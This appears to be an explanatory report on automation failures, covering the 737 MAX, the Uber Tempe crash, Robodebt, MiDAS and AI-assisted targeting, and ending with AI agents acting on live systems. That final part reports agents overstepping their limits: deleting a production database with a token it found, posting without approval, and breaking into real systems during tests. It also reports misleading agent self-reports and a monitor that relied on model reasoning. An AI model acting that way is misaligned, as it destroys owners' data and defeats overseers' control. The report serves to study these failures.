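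On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

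During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far each MCAS activation could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not update all of its safety documents. At the higher limit, two activations that the pilots didn't correct were enough to push the stabiliser as far nose-down as it would go.

The pilots were alert in both crashes, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing also knew that the warning for when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes, but it kept delivering them.

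The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down on a flight to Jakarta, but that crew stopped it. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely, but the captain's report did not mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. By late 2019 Boeing had changed how the sensors fed information to the cockpit and improved its manuals and pilot training, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

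### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The next table follows the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

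| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
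| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software also would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

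The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the drive looking down while the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

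Uber had removed two safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also turned off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Volvo's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

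### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow warned that adding safety devices can make such systems more complex and create new ways for them to fail.

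Knight Capital's accident closely matches Perrow's theory. Changes made years apart seemed harmless until they combined, and the losses grew faster than anyone could understand them. But the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. It is almost impossible to test whether a firm with so much old code would eventually have had some other accident even with that check. The theory fits the Tempe crash less well, because a person crossing in the middle of the block was an obvious hazard and Uber's own operators had met such pedestrians before.

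*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, helps explain the 737 MAX crashes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators therefore get less practice, but need the most skill when a failure happens. The Lion Air pilots were even worse off, because neither their manuals nor their training covered the software they had to take over from.

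Tempe is mainly a case of automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 by asking 40 people to steer a simulated plane and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored for faults. People caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when it kept changing. They caught nearly all of them when watching for faults was their only task, which suggests that divided attention was a large part of the problem.

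The automation in this experiment failed often, whereas real systems may go months without a serious error. This probably makes real failures harder to catch, since people in the research the NTSB reviewed were more likely to miss a failure when failures were rare.

Making a machine somewhat more reliable can make the whole system less safe, because people check it less carefully. Suppose it fails 1,000 times in a million uses and people miss 20% of the failures, so 200 do damage. Engineers then halve the failures to 500, but people relax and miss 67% of them, so 335 do damage. If the engineers had reduced the failures to 100, only 67 would do damage, even with the same relaxed checking. These rates are invented, but they show why a machine can be most dangerous when it still needs supervision but no longer seems to.

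### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Driver assistance is a consumer product with this problem. It steers and brakes a private car while the owner is supposed to watch the road. In May 2016, nearly two years before the Tempe crash, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when his car hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. The NTSB attributed that crash partly to the driver's inattention and over-reliance on automation, and it reached a similar conclusion about a 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

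The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had reviewed 956 reported crashes when it closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds beforehand. NHTSA's figures don't include a death rate per mile, so they can't show whether Autopilot was more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. They also leave out many minor crashes, because Tesla mostly received data on crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or similar device.

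Enterprise automation has a better record on the road, at least for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

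| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had only about three of the most serious crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, rather than exactly 95%, through chance alone. People outside the cars also seem to benefit. Waymo (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

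Waymo produces these comparisons itself, and some safety advocates call its data incomplete (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). An average human driver is also an easier standard to beat than a sober, careful one. But a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million driverless miles found a similar pattern, with 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*). The differences are large enough that Waymo's cars are very probably safer than average drivers where they operate.

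It is too early to be as confident about deaths. According to the NTSB, 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about three people would be expected to die over Waymo's 271 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one in twenty chance of no deaths over that distance.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by its rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

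Waymo's cars don't depend on a passenger to take over within seconds, so they avoid much of the problem that Bainbridge described. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, while a carmaker selling driver assistance has less control over where its customers drive and whether they pay attention. So for cars, the enterprise system currently looks safer than the consumer product, although a fault in a shared software update could affect a whole fleet.

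Each of the 737 MAX crashes killed more than ten times as many people as the 211 Autopilot crashes combined. An airliner carries many people at once, whereas accidents involving driver assistance mostly harm a few at a time.

### What carries over to AI

The analogy with language models is weakest in testing. Knight's engineers could have rerun Power Peg and found that it never stopped, and Boeing could repeatedly feed a false sensor reading into a simulator. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and people use it for tasks that its makers never listed. Passing a thousand tests is therefore weaker evidence about how it will handle the next case than it would be for software that follows fixed rules. Uber's software is a closer comparison because it had to interpret a street where unexpected things happen.

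Language models can also explain their answers, which MCAS couldn't do, but the explanations may be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations left out the pattern that influenced them. Later models may do better, but a supervisor who relies on such an explanation can become more confident in a wrong answer.

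The flexibility of language models could also prevent some accidents. A model monitoring Knight's systems might have read all 97 emails and connected them with the new code. Software that compared the Lion Air pilots' contradictory alarms and suggested a cause might have helped them. But people could also become complacent and stop reading the emails because they expected the model to do it.

The lesson about human supervision applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depends more on people's limits than on the kind of software. A person can prevent harm only if they have enough time, the right information and a way to stop the machine. Knight's staff had a fraction of a second before their account passed its limit, and the Lion Air pilots had switches but no explanation of what was wrong. A company that counts human approval as a safeguard for an AI agent should measure how often its staff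 catch planted errors during normal work.

Automatic limits should also carry over well to AI that takes actions. A cap on Knight's total positions would have worked without anyone understanding Power Peg, and a cap on how much money an AI agent can move would work even if nobody could explain its behaviour. The cap has to be outside the agent's control, and someone has to choose a sensible number. An equivalent limit on a chatbot's advice is much harder to design, because one short reply can be dangerous and no simple count would detect it. Automatic limits are therefore more useful for enterprise systems, and for consumer agents that spend money, than for ordinary chatbots.

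These cases are a poorer guide to slow harm. A plane crash brings investigators within hours, whereas a faulty accounting or benefits system can ruin people for years before anyone investigates. Even sudden accidents can follow warnings that attract little attention, such as the flight to Jakarta. Employees who learn to work around an AI system's mistakes may likewise never report them, so the next person faces the same fault without knowing the workaround.

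## What happens to people judged by an institution's automated system?

Two benefits systems from the 2010s, one in Australia and one in the US state of Michigan, show how an institution's software can harm people gradually through letters sent to individuals. Inquiries and lawsuits later documented both systems in detail.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only their annual income. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported, the department concluded that it had overpaid them.

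Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then studies until June on benefits with no earnings. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$300 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She gets a bill for A$3,900 although she owes nothing. These numbers are invented, but the royal commission's expert on averaging explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

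Robodebt went wrong by treating a mismatch between two sets of records as proof of a debt, rather than as a reason to ask questions. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. Some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disability or distress, and the department passed some debts to private collectors (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

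The Australian government raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report. The debts averaged about A$4,000 per person, which could easily be less than a lawyer would charge to fight one. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

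The press and the public were attacking Robodebt by the end of 2016, and members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help others. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, as a test case reached the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all the debts based on averaging.

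The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The court's ruling means the government had no lawful basis for demanding the money on the evidence it had, but it doesn't show how many of the 433,000 people had been overpaid.

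### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that cost about $50 million, to decide fraud cases. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against the contractors, MiDAS also spread wages evenly over each three-month quarter. Someone who lost a job mid-quarter could therefore appear to have worked while claiming benefits, the same error that Robodebt made on a larger scale.

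The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud by default and impose a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment. MiDAS also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some accusations concerned claims from as early as 2007 (InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). The agency collected the money by seizing wages and tax refunds. One woman declared bankruptcy, according to Bridge Magazine.

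Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Its well-known 93% error rate comes from an early review of more than 20,000 cases and applies only to fraud findings that no human had checked. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, but the implied 92% error rate is less reliable as an overall rate because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so some missed the deadline to appeal (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

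Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone that year. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in compensation, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. Shared equally among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused could claim.

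### The Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

As far as the public record shows, neither Robodebt nor MiDAS learned from data. They applied rules that people had written, so they are evidence about automated institutions more than about modern AI. The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is closer to modern AI because, from 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials who checked high-scoring applications did not know why the scores were high.

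The model was only one cause of the Dutch benefits scandal. Human-run fraud investigations had already targeted groups of parents, and officials applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a small error could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was ordinary software, not AI. Its bugs made money appear to be missing from the accounts of people who ran local branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, and some went to prison. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

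| | Software | Main years | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | 2015–2019 | About 433,000 given debts |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | 2013–2015 | About 40,000 accused of fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Partly a self-learning model | 2005–2019 | Tens of thousands of families |
| Horizon | Ordinary accounting software | 1999–2015 | More than 900 convicted |

### Why the errors lasted

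All four institutions presumed that their records were right. From about 2000, English courts also presumed, as a rule of evidence, that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A branch manager could hardly produce that evidence without Horizon's error logs, which the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled.

That presumption moved the burden of proof to the person with the least information. A Robodebt recipient had to find old payslips, and a MiDAS claimant had to answer a questionnaire they might never have seen. Someone who didn't reply might have been guilty, ill, frightened or living at another address. Both agencies could count every such case as money owed, so a high rate of unanswered accusations looked like success.

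An automated system can repeat the same mistake in case after case. If officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, and their mistakes are independent, having a second official review every refusal reduces wrongful refusals to 1%. A computer with the same error rate will normally refuse the same 10% again. Human reviewers often don't solve the problem either, because they may start from the computer's answer, and automation complacency makes them less likely to question it.

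The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government tell people when it uses automated decisions, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and consider creating a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rule could have helped a lot with Robodebt, since anyone who understood averaging could see the problem. Publication would help less with a learned model, whose workings may not be clear even to an expert who has the code.

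### Arrests, health cover and jobs

More recent cases involve software closer to modern AI, but courts have established few of the facts. The next table separates errors that officials have acknowledged from settlements and allegations.

| Case | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match | Proven error; city settled in 2024 |
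| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland, 2021 | Same | Alleged |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Same | Alleged |
| UnitedHealth | An algorithm led to wrongful refusals of care for older patients | Alleged |
| iTutorGroup | Software automatically rejected older job applicants | Settled in 2023 |
| Workday | Screening tools disadvantaged applicants over 40 | Alleged |
| Eightfold | Hiring tools secretly scored applicants | Alleged |
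| Meta, 2026 | AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on staff on protected leave | Alleged |

The Maryland, Florida, Eightfold and Meta cases are all in Atherton's list of database entries from May to July 2026.

Robert Williams's arrest shows how a human check can fail. Detroit police ran a blurry image of a shoplifter through facial recognition, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. They put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked Williams. Her choice did little to confirm the match, because software that searches for faces like the thief's will return someone who looks like the thief. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The city paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. Nobody publishes how many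 such searches American police make, so the error rate can't be calculated from the known wrongful arrests.

The UnitedHealth lawsuit, filed in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that it has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both appeal figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and nearly 100%, depending on how many of the 99,800 unchallenged refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

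Harm from hiring software is even harder for individuals to detect, because most rejected applicants would have been rejected anyway. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software and got none of them. Because the same software screens applicants for many employers, a biased score could shut someone out of much of the job market. That would be a serious loss of livelihood, though no court has yet found that it happened.

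### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 157 people died, most of them children, and at least 95 were injured, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. If AI contributed to the strike, this would be a case of enterprise harm to third parties, and by far the deadliest in this section.

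A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to check that the building was a military target (Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The US military has said only that the attack "correlated" with one of its strikes. AI's role is officially unresolved. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October, and officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the November elections (Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026)).

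The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. According to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected.

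Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled the target list over many years. Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the mistake, since an internet search would have found the school. Bloomberg's later investigation gives AI a larger part. Its sources say that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, took the outdated record and recommended the site for attack, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). CNN's sources describe almost the opposite failure, in which officials ignored the targeting platform's warnings that its intelligence was out of date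 for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

These accounts can be reconciled. People could have made the original error, software could have passed it on, and hurried staff could have accepted the recommendation while dismissing the warning. In none of the accounts did software launch the attack on its own. How much AI mattered depends on whether the strike would have happened without Maven. If the site was already on a list that the military would have worked through anyway, AI made little difference. But AI may have been decisive if slower work would have given someone time to compare old and new satellite images.

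This dispute has been handled less carefully in databases. An entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran to an "AI-enabled target recognition error" but labels the event a hazard rather than an incident, apparently because the source article was mostly about detecting sea mines.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026)). Using AI this way could help if it draws on fresh evidence, such as new satellite images, but if it relies on the same outdated records, it will probably confirm their mistakes.

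### Human officials make mistakes too

People wrongly accused claimants, arrested innocent suspects and bombed schools long before they had software, so a system's error rate should be compared with that of the officials it replaces. On narrow predictions, those officials often do worse. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with a formula or statistical rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts clearly beat them in only a small minority of studies.

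*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates from a simulation that an algorithm deciding whom to release before trial in New York could have jailed up to 42% fewer people than judges did, with no increase in missed court dates. Results can be weaker in practice. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending after Virginia gave judges risk scores to help with sentencing, partly because judges often didn't follow the scores.

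The advantage also isn't universal. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, was right about 65% of the time, while small groups of people recruited online were right 67% of the time from a short description of each defendant. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the military's Maven system correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Maven figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate what current software can do.

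Michigan provides the most direct comparison of benefits decisions made with and without staff. A fuller state review, which Robert Charette described in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Even the lower figure is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much staff reduced errors.

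The studies in which machines do well relied on a reliable record of the right answers, which Robodebt and MiDAS lacked. Researchers could see whether a released defendant came back to court and score the algorithm accordingly. Australia's department had no such check on its averages, though it could have created one cheaply by comparing a random sample of a few hundred debts with real payslips.

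Automated mistakes are easier to undo together than human ones. In 2020, Australia could cancel all the debts it had calculated by averaging income because a single rule had produced them. If hundreds of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, someone would have had to reopen every file.

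## What goes wrong when firms let AI agents act on live systems?

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete within seconds the kind of records that let Australia cancel its Robodebt debts. Several companies have lost or exposed data after giving agents such access, though most public accounts come from the firms involved, which often blame each other.

### Goals, tools and credentials

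An agent needs a goal, tools and credentials to do useful work inside a company. The goal is often a sentence or two of plain English, such as "find out why customers can't log in". The tools let the underlying language model read files, run commands and send requests to outside services. The credentials prove to those services that a request comes from a legitimate customer. One common type is a token, a long string of characters that works like a password for programs.

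An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Agents are useful for messy problems because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, but the employee who set the goal may not expect the steps the agent takes.

A company can tell an agent never to delete a database, but the instruction works only if the model follows it. The company can also give the agent an access token that lacks permission to delete databases, which works even if the model ignores every instruction.

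### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

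1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
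4. It sent one request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Railway's software accepted the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held live customer data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

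When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the sequence of events, but Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* cautions that such a "confession" is generated text and doesn't show real understanding. An agent's account of the damage can also be wrong. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a startup's database in July 2025, the startup's founder said he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion (Fortune (2025)).

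Railway disputes parts of Crane's story. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered all the data and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the recovery came two days after the loss. Early reports made the damage look permanent, and the OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), counts all the backups as deleted.

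The two companies also disagree about tokens. Crane says every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a program can reach, rather than what it can do there. So even a token for managing the live site's domains might have been able to delete the site's database.

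The lack of an undo option was probably the most important fault. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs only after the PocketOS deletion. With that delay in place, Crane could have reversed the agent's mistake in minutes.

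Crane says both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and concludes that such rules can't be the only protection. That conclusion seems right, because the delay would have worked whatever the model did.

### Bad advice, stolen accounts and a lost TV series

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted incorrect advice without the employee's approval, and the colleague followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data that they had no permission to view. *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (Mann) first reported the incident, and Meta confirmed it. Meta gave it the company's second-highest severity rating, but there was reportedly no evidence that anyone exploited the access, and other security problems contributed (Privacy Guides'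 *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026)).

According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, Meta stressed that the agent itself made no technical changes. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with relatively little authority still did damage by giving bad advice to someone who could change live systems. A human colleague could have given the same advice, but probably not while acting on someone else's instructions and without telling that person.

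In May 2026, one of Meta's support bots reportedly let attackers take over Instagram accounts. Any bot that can restore access to a locked account is an obvious target, because it has to tell the owner from an impostor, and an attacker can keep trying new stories. Such a bot has to withstand deliberate attacks as well as avoid the kind of accidental harm that a coding agent inside a company can cause.

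The loss of a Swedish reality series' finished edit probably shouldn't count as an AI failure. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edit of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into its server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's finding deserves more weight than the anonymous claims. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) put the loss at hundreds of days of work. The raw footage survived, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027.

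Individual users have had similar accidents with agents. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, mentions the investor Matt Shumer, who said in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Such accidents could become more common in consumer AI too as more people let agents run on their computers.

### When a test reached the real internet

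In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access and should break into a fictional target, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In the worst case, the model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

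Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The later, harsher assessment concludes that the models tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the worst case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

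An AI agent can fail rarely on average but often in one particular situation. Three of the four incidents came from a search of 141,006 test runs (Anthropic) and involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But most of the other runs probably didn't involve the same conditions. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted target. The model from the worst case took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

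These tests are a poor guide to how often an agent processing invoices will misbehave, because the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar cases in which models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot escaped from tests, so the problem isn't limited to one developer.

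A monitoring tool that Anthropic tried would have missed the worst case because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. This matters for any company that uses AI to supervise its agents.

### Four conditions for disaster

*I Violated Every Principle* (2026), an analysis by the security research firm IANS, attributes the PocketOS loss to excessive access, fragile backups and a design that let one mistake spread too far. The lack of a pause before irreversible actions was another cause. The other cases had some, but not all, of these weaknesses.

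| | PocketOS | Meta's forum agent | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions wider than the task | A token for web domains could delete databases | The agent could post without approval | The models could reach the open internet |
| No separation of test from live systems | A staging task reached live data | Not relevant | A supposedly isolated test reached real companies |
| Backups within the agent's reach | One request removed the data and the visible backups | Not relevant | Not relevant |
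| No pause before the harmful act | No confirmation and no undo | Nobody reviewed the post | The usual safeguards were off |

Pausing an agent for human approval takes little time if only irreversible actions need it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, only one of them is irreversible, and each approval takes ten seconds. Approving only the irreversible action would take ten seconds a day, while approving all of them would take an employee almost three hours, and the employee would soon become complacent about checking them.

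Deciding which actions need approval is harder. The agent is a bad judge of this. PocketOS's agent, for example, apparently mistook live data for test data. The service receiving the request usually has better information about whether a volume is live. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's delay is less of a nuisance, but it works only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

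### Do most firms have rogue agents?

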